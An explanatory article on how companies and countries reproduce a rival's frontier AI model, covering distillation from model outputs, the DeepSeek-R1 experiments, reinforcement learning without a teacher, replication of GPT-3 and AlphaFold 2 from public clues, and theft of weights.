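# Reverse engineering a rival's frontier AI model: copying, open release and national competition

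## What does it mean to reverse engineer an AI model?

Reverse engineering usually means studying a finished product to work out how it was made. In artificial intelligence, the term is used more loosely for the ways a company or government that is behind in the field tries to reproduce what a leading foreign model can do. These leading models are called frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. The best known are American, and the best-known attempts to match them, between 2024 and 2026, are Chinese. American companies also borrow from Chinese ones, and governments elsewhere face similar decisions.

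Replication means reproducing a rival's capability by any route, with or without the rival's outputs. Diffusion is the wider process by which a capability spreads from its first developer to others. Someone who downloads a published model gains a capability through diffusion without replicating it. A resemblance between two models does not prove that one is a copy, because laboratories read the same papers and can reach the same idea within months of each other.

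### What a model consists of

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Text is converted into numbers, each layer transforms the output of the layer before it, and the last layer predicts the text that should come next. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. A model learns its weights in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A leading model's weights probably fill a file of several terabytes, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board.

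The architecture is the plan of the network, which specifies how many layers it has and what happens in each. Most leading models use some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, so the broad plan is public, but the refinements are often secret. The training data include trillions of words from the internet, examples that people wrote for training, rankings of competing answers, and a growing amount of text from other AI models. The training recipe is the sequence of steps and settings that turns data into weights, and running it takes practical know-how. Toner points out that a secret of this kind may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers who change jobs often take such secrets with them.

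A copier who has only the weights can use and adapt the model but has not learned how to make its successor. With the recipe, a copier would know how to make the successor but, without the weights, would still have to pay for the training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, describes the stages of that training. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model makes predictions on an immense number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but is a poor assistant.

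Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. One part is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model makes attempts, people or programs score them, and the algorithm reinforces the better ones. In mathematics and programming, a program can score an answer by checking whether it is right. Many recent models have also learned to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Finally, the company builds a product around the model, with a chat page, filters and tools.

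The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each question, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger training runs. This matters for copying because post-training takes less compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models) and relies partly on worked examples, which a rival's model can supply.

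### What an outsider sees

The leading American companies sell their best models as online services. Customers type into a chat page or connect their software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs in the provider's data centre, so customers receive its answers but not its weights. They also do not learn the model's size, its architecture or what went into its training, and several providers show only a summary of the reasoning trace. The provider can monitor what customers ask and can close their accounts.

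Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and retrain it. Once thousands of people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them. The release has to reveal the architecture, because the weights would be useless without it. The developer may still keep the training data and code secret, so even an open-weight release can give outsiders the finished model without the means to make it.

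Most Chinese developers have released their best models this way, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains, but the practice is not strictly divided by nationality. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, notes that the Chinese search company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Meanwhile, Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases, as was Meta, previously the main American advocate of open ones.

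In 1944, several American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan. Soviet engineers took one apart, measured the pieces, and by 1947 were flying a close copy, the Tu-4. Someone who wants to copy an online AI model has no such object to take apart, but can ask the model as many questions as they can pay for and the provider allows. Unlike the measurements of a wing, which still leave the whole wing to be built, the model's answers can go straight into the training data of another model.

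If a model's weights are public, engineers can examine them directly. But the weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, and engineers can learn little from them about how the developer produced them. Anyone who only wants the model's capability can copy the file without understanding it.

### Four routes to a rival's capability

| Route | What it needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the model's answers | Access to the service; a capable model of one's own to train | Training data that shortens or replaces some stages of development; never the weights themselves |
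| Rebuilding its methods from public clues | Skilled researchers; compute for experiments | A working method, which the copier understands and can improve |
| Hiring its people, or buying the same data and training tasks | Money; an employer that researchers want to join | Unwritten know-how; expert examples and exercises like the rival's |
| Stealing weights or secrets | A break-in or an insider | With weights, the whole model at once; with secrets, a design or method that the thief still has to put to work |

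Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The technique is common. Google makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research, mostly without complaint. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which breaches the provider's terms and which American sources call adversarial or malicious. Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It speeds up or skips certain phases of training, but the copier must still run the training process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that distillation also cannot directly surpass the best existing model, because it needs an existing teacher.

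Laboratories can also buy data from human experts instead of distilling a rival's model. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts in medicine, finance or mathematics to solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from inside the AI company Zyphra, describes this as distilling from humans. It argues that Chinese laboratories distil from American models mainly because models are far cheaper and less trouble than people, and that these laboratories could turn to Chinese experts if they lost access. But Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that one Chinese team tried domestic data vendors and found the quality so unreliable that the attempt wasted time and money. One team's experience does not settle the matter, but it is direct evidence, and the Zyphra post concedes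 that its author does not know the Chinese data market well. The post is more reliable on reinforcement learning, where a model has to train on its own attempts and a rival's answers can give it little more than a start.

Developers can try to rebuild a rival's model from public clues in papers, product announcements and the product's behaviour. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team used limited public information to come fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The leaders can use this method too, by reading Chinese papers and taking apart Chinese open-weight models.

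Hiring may even favour the leader. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some researchers do leave leading companies for smaller ones, such as OpenAI for the French developer Mistral, but the leading companies usually pay more.

Toner lists three cases of theft. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act; much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, much of it probably suitable for training advanced models. None of the three cases involved the weights of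 a frontier model. Weights would be the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief would get the model's capabilities without the research team, the months of work or the cost of training.

### The developers and their unequal compute

Three American companies lead: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Elon Musk's xAI and Meta also train large models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs.

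The Chinese developers fall into two groups with rather different prospects. Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, are technology conglomerates with other income. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are much smaller and concentrate on AI. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that the smaller companies' businesses also differ from one another. MiniMax relies mostly on consumer products and earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, while Z.ai earned about the same share of its revenue by running models on its customers' machines. High-Flyer, an investment firm, backs DeepSeek.

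Chinese developers have far less compute than their American rivals, though the size of the gap depends on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly sixteen to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts compute by owner, and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and the combined share of five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at over 70%.

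The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which are substantial. Epoch AI's middle estimate, with a wide margin either way, is that smuggling through 2025 supplied about a third of China's compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, attributes a fifth of China's supply to smuggling and nearly a quarter to remote access, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Even with generous allowances for both, the gap remains large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, at least twice what all Chinese companies together are known to own.

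Chinese AI developers are also short of money. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn between them. The smaller Chinese laboratories make no profit and, as Hindustan Times explains, must keep releasing new models to raise operating funds. A developer in that position has a strong financial reason not to pay to repeat a discovery that somebody else has already made.

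### Three issues at stake

The speed of diffusion is usually measured by the lag, or how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's lag is about six and a half months. If that is right, any danger in the most powerful American model will appear in a Chinese one roughly half a year later, so companies and regulators have about that long to prepare.

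When a follower releases its model's weights, anyone with the hardware to run the model can use its capabilities, including other followers and criminals. It is less clear whether the release also speeds up AI progress as a whole. The leader learns little from a copy of its own work, but it may learn a lot from whatever the follower added.

A country without a leading developer can buy a rival's service or pay for a domestic version that will probably be worse. Buying gets it a better model today but leaves it exposed if the supplier cuts it off. The leading country must decide how much to burden its own companies in order to hinder copying. It must also decide whether it can risk pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development to gain time for safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why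 the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

The US and China may not want the same thing from AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers and the country's AI industry as a whole care more about efficient models and wide adoption than about reaching human-level AI first. A copy that is six months out of date but cheap to run may serve those purposes well.

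## How can one model learn from another model's answers?

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. Someone copying a rival's model has to use a cruder form, because customers see much less of the model than the rival's engineers do.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with the single token that came next. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) instead trained a student model on a teacher model's full set of probabilities, because the probabilities of wrong answers carry information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a model that classifies pictures may give a BMW only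 a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot.

There is a snag. A good teacher puts nearly all the probability on the right answer, and the leftovers are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the probabilities with a number T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

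Here zᵢ is the teacher's score for token i. Setting T to 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T flattens them. The same formula, at the same temperature, turns the student's scores into its own probabilities qᵢ. Training then reduces the distillation loss:

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor T² keeps the corrections about the same size at any temperature. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

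Suppose, to make this concrete, that a vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "The vet weighed the".

| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 2 | Student's probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.576 |
| cat | 2 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.212 |
| teapot | −2 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.212 |

The student already favours "dog", but it gives "cat" and "teapot" equal chances. Without the factor T², its loss is 0.85 and the lowest possible loss is 0.71. Training moves each score in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's, so "dog" goes up (by 0.13 units), "cat" goes up a little (0.05) and "teapot" comes down (0.18). If the student learned only from the written word "dog", training would push "cat" and "teapot" down by equal amounts. Training a real model repeats this at every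 position in the text, over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

Hinton and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. When trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, the small network made 74. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training set, so its only information about 3s came from the probability the large network assigned to 3 for images of other digits. After they adjusted one setting, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

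### Learning from text alone

A company distilling its own model can read all these probabilities, but a customer usually can't. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that distillation in the original sense is impossible through a commercial API because the service doesn't expose the probabilities. Most of what people now call distillation is training on text that a stronger model has written.

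The idea of using text as a substitute for a model's probabilities is older than chatbots. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) applied it to shrinking translation systems. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible translation of a sentence, but the number of possible translations grows exponentially with length, so summing over them all is infeasible. Kim and Rush instead had the teacher translate the training sentences, kept roughly the translation it rated most probable, and trained the student on the results as if a person had written them. In one test, that translation accounted for only about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Their best student still ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

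Kim and Rush also mention the alternative of drawing translations from the teacher at random. Averaged over enough draws, this gives the same loss as the full sum. A paying chatbot customer gets something close to these random draws. Asked a thousand times to continue the sentence about the vet, the teacher in the table would write "dog" about 879 times, "cat" about 119 times and "teapot" about twice. These counts approximate the teacher's probabilities, but the copier has to buy a thousand answers to get them, while the owner can read the probabilities from one calculation.

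Text has a practical advantage over probabilities. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) explains that matching probabilities during training requires running the teacher repeatedly, whereas the teacher can generate its text once, beforehand. The copier can then train any number of students on that text.

The copier writes a large set of questions, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to predict the rest, token by token. This filtering matters a great deal, and it is easiest in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. Much of today's distillation is less direct. According to Interconnects, developers mostly have a strong model clean and refine data they already have, using many tokens to get a few good ones.

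### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

In the best-documented case, DeepSeek copied its own model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces, and then used it to teach smaller models.

DeepSeek gathered about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were solutions to reasoning problems. An earlier version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept only the correct ones that were readable and didn't mix languages. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, because the reasoning ones include the whole trace, and total a little over 4 billion tokens.

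The students were open-weight models from two other companies, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek trained them to predict the text in two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. The paper reports plain fine-tuning on written examples, although Epoch AI says the experiment used the teacher's probabilities. Because the students learned from written examples, the experiment is a good guide to what an outsider could do with access to full traces.

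The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on a single try. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
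|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters, 37 billion active per token) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

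In January 2025, a student model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. The scores were surprising then, though these tests are easy for the best models of late 2026.

The second-to-last row is the most useful for judging what the copying achieved. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, without showing it R1's answers. At 512 attempts per step, the model had to write over five million attempts itself. It still finished about 26 points behind the distilled model on AIME and 7 points behind on GPQA. Guo and colleagues conclude that a small model may not match distillation even with an enormous amount of reinforcement learning. But they tried only one recipe on one base model, and the comparison leaves out the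 cost of making the teacher. Leaving out that cost is realistic for a copier, because someone else has already paid it.

### The teacher, the student and the amount of data

A copier has to choose a teacher, a student and a quantity of data, and it would be handy to know in advance how they combine. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this at Apple by training many pairs of models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They scored each model by its loss on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. In simplified form, their formula is:

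Lₛ = Lₜ + M × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

The student's loss Lₛ starts from the teacher's loss Lₜ and adds a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty shrinks as the student's size N and the number of training tokens D grow; A, B, α, β and γ are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. M depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved by training alone. The teacher's size doesn't appear at all. A large teacher and a small one with the same loss produce equally good students. (As written, the formula never lets a student do better than its teacher, although some students in the experiments did.)

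A better teacher model produces a better student up to a point. Past that point the student gets worse, because it can no longer imitate the teacher closely enough to benefit. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. The strongest model on the market may therefore not be the best one for a copier with a small model to learn from.

Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation is worth doing. With enough data and compute, ordinary training always catches up with it. Distillation is better only if the student's training budget stays under a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A copier that is short of compute and can buy access to a rival's finished model meets both conditions. But the study's numbers don't carry over to copying, because it covered pre-training with the teacher's full probabilities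 on models far below frontier size, whereas a copier buys text and uses it mostly in post-training.

Training on another model's answers can take far less text than pre-training. DeepSeek's experiment used 4 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion on which it pre-trained the model underneath R1. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting Claude's answers on a large scale, may have gathered around 100 billion. Epoch AI reached that estimate by multiplying ten million exchanges by a guess of 10,000 tokens each. In Interconnects, Lambert allows up to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates 150 to 400 billion for MiniMax and Moonshot together. The length of the exchanges is the most uncertain part of both estimates. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune Olmo 3, a fully open American model, and he thinks ten times as much would be reasonable.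 So even the low estimate for MiniMax would be enough to matter in post-training, though it is under 1% of a pre-training set like DeepSeek's.

### What copies badly

In 2023 many people believed that cheap imitations had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that belief by training small open models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. The results looked good at first, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

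The team then ran tests whose answers could be marked right or wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 afterwards, while the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17 to 10. The models had instead picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the trained model also did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training, and its tone became almost uniformly authoritative. Crowd workers without expertise assumed that confident answers were correct.

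Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test, the larger model's score rose from 20 to 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning only helps draw that knowledge out. A copier who wanted ChatGPT's whole range of abilities would need either a far larger and more varied collection of answers or a better base model.

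Copiers have since acquired both, along with reasoning traces. An ordinary chatbot answer mostly gives a conclusion, perhaps with a tidy explanation. A trace shows the model trying an approach, checking it, finding a mistake and going back. A student model can apply this procedure to problems outside its training data, which it cannot do with a memorised fact. This gives providers an obvious reason to hide their traces, and Interconnects suspects that Google stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation.

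Traces alone do not explain the improvement between 2023 and 2025. DeepSeek's students also had almost thirty times as much teacher text as Gudibande's largest set, better base models, and answers that DeepSeek had checked. Three-quarters of the training examples and most of the tests were in mathematics or programming, so a similar result could have been expected from the 2023 finding that narrow imitation works.

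Factual knowledge still seems to transfer poorly to small students. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model came within 5 points of R1 on MATH-500 but was 22 points behind on GPQA, which requires some knowledge of science. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, also tend to be worse at recalling facts. By its estimates, the students seem to have needed orders of magnitude less pre-training compute than undistilled models with similar scores on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold, though it calls this weakly supported. A few mathematics scores can therefore make a distilled model look more capable than it is overall.

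Learning long tasks raises a different problem. During training, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) formalizes this mismatch. An early mistake can put the student in a situation that none of the teacher's examples cover. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) stresses that this is particularly serious in reasoning, where an early deviation changes every later step.

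Researchers address this problem with on-policy distillation. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at each point, so the student gets corrections to the mistakes it actually makes. As described in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), this method again requires the teacher's probabilities. A model's owner has them, as does anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, but customers of a closed service generally do not. A follower can therefore use better methods to learn from another follower's open model than from the leader's closed one.

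Even good traces don't suit every student. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) summarises earlier findings that weaker students learn more from coarse reasoning and stronger ones from detailed steps. Interconnects adds that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. It calls this kind of training a research problem, and solving it is harder than buying the answers.

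### Is distilled data only a starting point?

There is a reasonable argument that distillation matters much less than the headlines suggest. Developers use distilled text mainly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which brings the large gains and has to run on the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning also needs practice problems, reliable marking and engineering, which a rival's answers can't supply. If the rival cut off access, a developer could let its own model attempt each problem many times, train it on the successes, and start reinforcement learning from there.

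DeepSeek had in effect already run the experiment. Before R1 it made R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning without any worked examples. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each one a reward r for being correct and in the right format, and then computed its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, within two points of the finished R1. It scored higher than R1 on GPQA. Its answers grew longer and it began to check its own work, although nobody had shown it how.

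However, R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning and followed instructions badly, scoring 46.6 on an instruction-following test where R1 later scored 83.3. To fix this, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable examples. It made these examples itself, using human annotators and another of its models to rewrite R1-Zero's outputs. The resulting model was at first worse at mathematics, scoring 59.0 on AIME before further reinforcement learning brought its score back up to 74.0.

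R1-Zero may not have learned to reason independently, because Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used in pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these on purpose. To test the method without reasoning traces to copy, the team applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced the first reasoning model, so it can't have learned from that model's traces. It scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned conventionally. This shows that the method can work without such traces, though the success was much smaller than R1-Zero's. The result also depends on the base model, since DeepSeek's first attempts, on its own models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, produced no worthwhile gains on AIME.

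The reply to the sceptical case is that a good start saves a great deal of compute, as the formula for the advantage shows. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance of even one success in a group of 16 attempts is about 1.6%. Otherwise every attempt fails and gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If worked examples first raise the success rate to one in ten, the chance of at least one success rises to 81%, and the same compute gives the model something to learn from about fifty times as often.

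A model's starting success rate on the hardest problems may be practically zero. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that when a model can't find even a partly correct line of reasoning, it needs expert solutions, expanded into steps it can follow, to learn effectively. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that a teacher can pass on knowledge and ways of reasoning that rewards for correct answers do not teach. Its experiments include student models with only 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about frontier models. In both cases, human experts or an open-weight model could be the teacher instead of a foreign rival, though this would cost money.

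DeepSeek's own figures give a rough idea of the saving. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours of chip time. R1, which could draw on R1-Zero's output, took 41,000 hours, plus 5,000 to create the examples. The two runs had different aims, so the comparison is imprecise, but it is consistent with the 32-billion-parameter test. The saving in money was small, since R1-Zero's entire run cost only about $200,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

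Reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger part of training, which makes a rival's answers less useful in one way and more useful in another. Interconnects observes that most of the compute for reinforcement learning goes on generating the model's own attempts, which a rival's answers cannot replace. But each wasted attempt also uses more compute when the task is to repair a large program, over hours and with many tools, than when it is to solve a competition problem. R1-Zero proved that a strong base model can learn to reason without a teacher. How much a developer loses by doing without one depends on the skill. Plenty of models can now teach mathematics, but in Lambert's judgement none quite matched Claude in early 2026 at working through long tasks with tools. MiniMax and Moonshot were allegedly collecting examples of that work.

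## How do labs rebuild a rival's advance without its answers?

A developer that can't train on a rival's answers can still learn a lot from the rival's announcement. Research is expensive largely because most ideas fail. Suppose a company has ten promising ideas, each costing $5 million to test, and only one works. If it tests them in random order, it will spend $27.5 million on average to find the one that works. A competitor that has heard which idea worked spends $5 million. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954, followed within seven weeks by a second runner.

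Real announcements are vaguer than that. Papers, hints and researchers who change employers narrow the search further, but the follower still has to get its own version working. The table shows that the time this takes varies a good deal. It lists training compute in arithmetic operations, except for GPT-3, where dollar figures are more informative.

| | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 2 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
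| Developer and date | OpenAI, May 2020 | DeepMind, late 2020 | OpenAI, September 2024 |
| What was public | Architecture, settings and training process | Five design ideas | The general approach, and evidence that more compute helped |
| Follower | Meta's OPT-175B | University of Washington's RoseTTAFold | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Time to follow | 23 months | About 7 months | 4 months |
| Follower's team | 11 core members | A small academic group | 18 core contributors |
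| Final training run, original | About $12 million | About 3 × 10²¹ | Perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Final training run, follower | About $1.7 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ or more | About 4 × 10²⁴ |

Oddly, the follower with the most information took the longest.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters that could pick up a new task from a few examples. OpenAI sold access to it and kept the weights private, but published most of the method for building it. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, used public records and exchanges with about 30 experts to trace how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed.

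DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's release. Google took about 18 months to produce one. Both already had the engineers, data and compute. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that larger models would improve so predictably. DeepMind is a less clear example, because Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, and he recalls that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 then gave the effort an organisational push.

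Meta was the first to succeed in an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, with OPT-175B in May 2022. The only other explicit attempt Rethink Priorities found was by EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, which used donated compute and got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters. Rethink Priorities concludes that compute was the scarcest input, followed by people who knew how to train models of this size, and that data and ideas were not serious obstacles. Compute for a typical project cost roughly 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text, though both ratios are very uncertain.

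This explains EleutherAI's difficulties better than Meta's. The compute for OPT-175B, including trial and error, cost an estimated $6 million, compared with $49 million for GPT-3, and Meta could have afforded either sum in 2020. Most of the 23 months passed before Meta started the project, and it then had a trained model in about 78 days, so its priorities probably mattered more than its budget. The study's ranking of what sped up replication supports this, since it puts publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, ahead of donated compute and free software for large training runs.

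Coming second also explains only part of the fall in cost. Much of the fall came from better chips, which by 2022 were up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. Rethink Priorities estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's settings saved only about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it. Knowing that GPT-3 worked helped more. Rethink Priorities guesses that without OpenAI's papers, another six months would have passed before anyone else discovered either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the pattern of improvement with size (the plausible range is one to 18 months).

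Meta's OPT-175B did not quite equal GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tests when given no examples, but lagged on average when given some. Cottier's study counted a model as a replication if its scores were within 2% of the original's, which OPT-175B only just managed. Cottier later wrote that a fresh assessment would probably not count it as a successful replication. By that stricter standard, the delay in replicating GPT-3 was longer than 23 months, although other companies had by then built different models that were at least as good.

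### AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of small units called residues, and the way a chain folds largely determines what the protein does. Every two years, research groups compete to predict the shapes of proteins whose structures are not yet public. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined the system in a half-hour talk and gave no release date. Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher in David Baker's group at the University of Washington, recalled in Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'* that "it felt like I just lost my job."

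Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list the five ideas that DeepMind had revealed:

- AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, where earlier systems started from statistics computed from them.
- It used attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of the chain to each other.
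- It passed information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for a map of distances between residues.
- It then refined the positions of the atoms directly, with a network that gives consistent results however the molecule is turned.
- DeepMind trained all of this together, working back from errors in the final shape.

The talk did not explain how to connect the parts, so the group tried many arrangements and found one that clearly beat its own earlier system. Working from ideas had given the group a method it understood well enough to extend. Baek and her colleagues added a third track for positions in three-dimensional space, which exchanges information with the other two throughout. With the same training data, the three-track network did better than the two-track one. It could also predict how several proteins fit together, although it had trained only on single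 ones.

By 15 May 2021 the new system, RoseTTAFold, was running in a continuous blind test, where it outperformed every other server over the following month. The paper came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* announced that the researchers had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. That description is fair but generous, since Epoch AI's estimates, read off a chart, are 80.3 for RoseTTAFold and 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

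It is unclear why RoseTTAFold fell short of AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest that computer memory may have limited the size of their models, and they had to train on fragments totalling 260 residues. They also mention that DeepMind might have had a better design, and that it used days of computing for a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes. Training compute does not settle the question, because it is uncertain which model used more. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much as AlphaFold 2, but the same calculation with the top speed usually quoted for the chips would give about twice as much.

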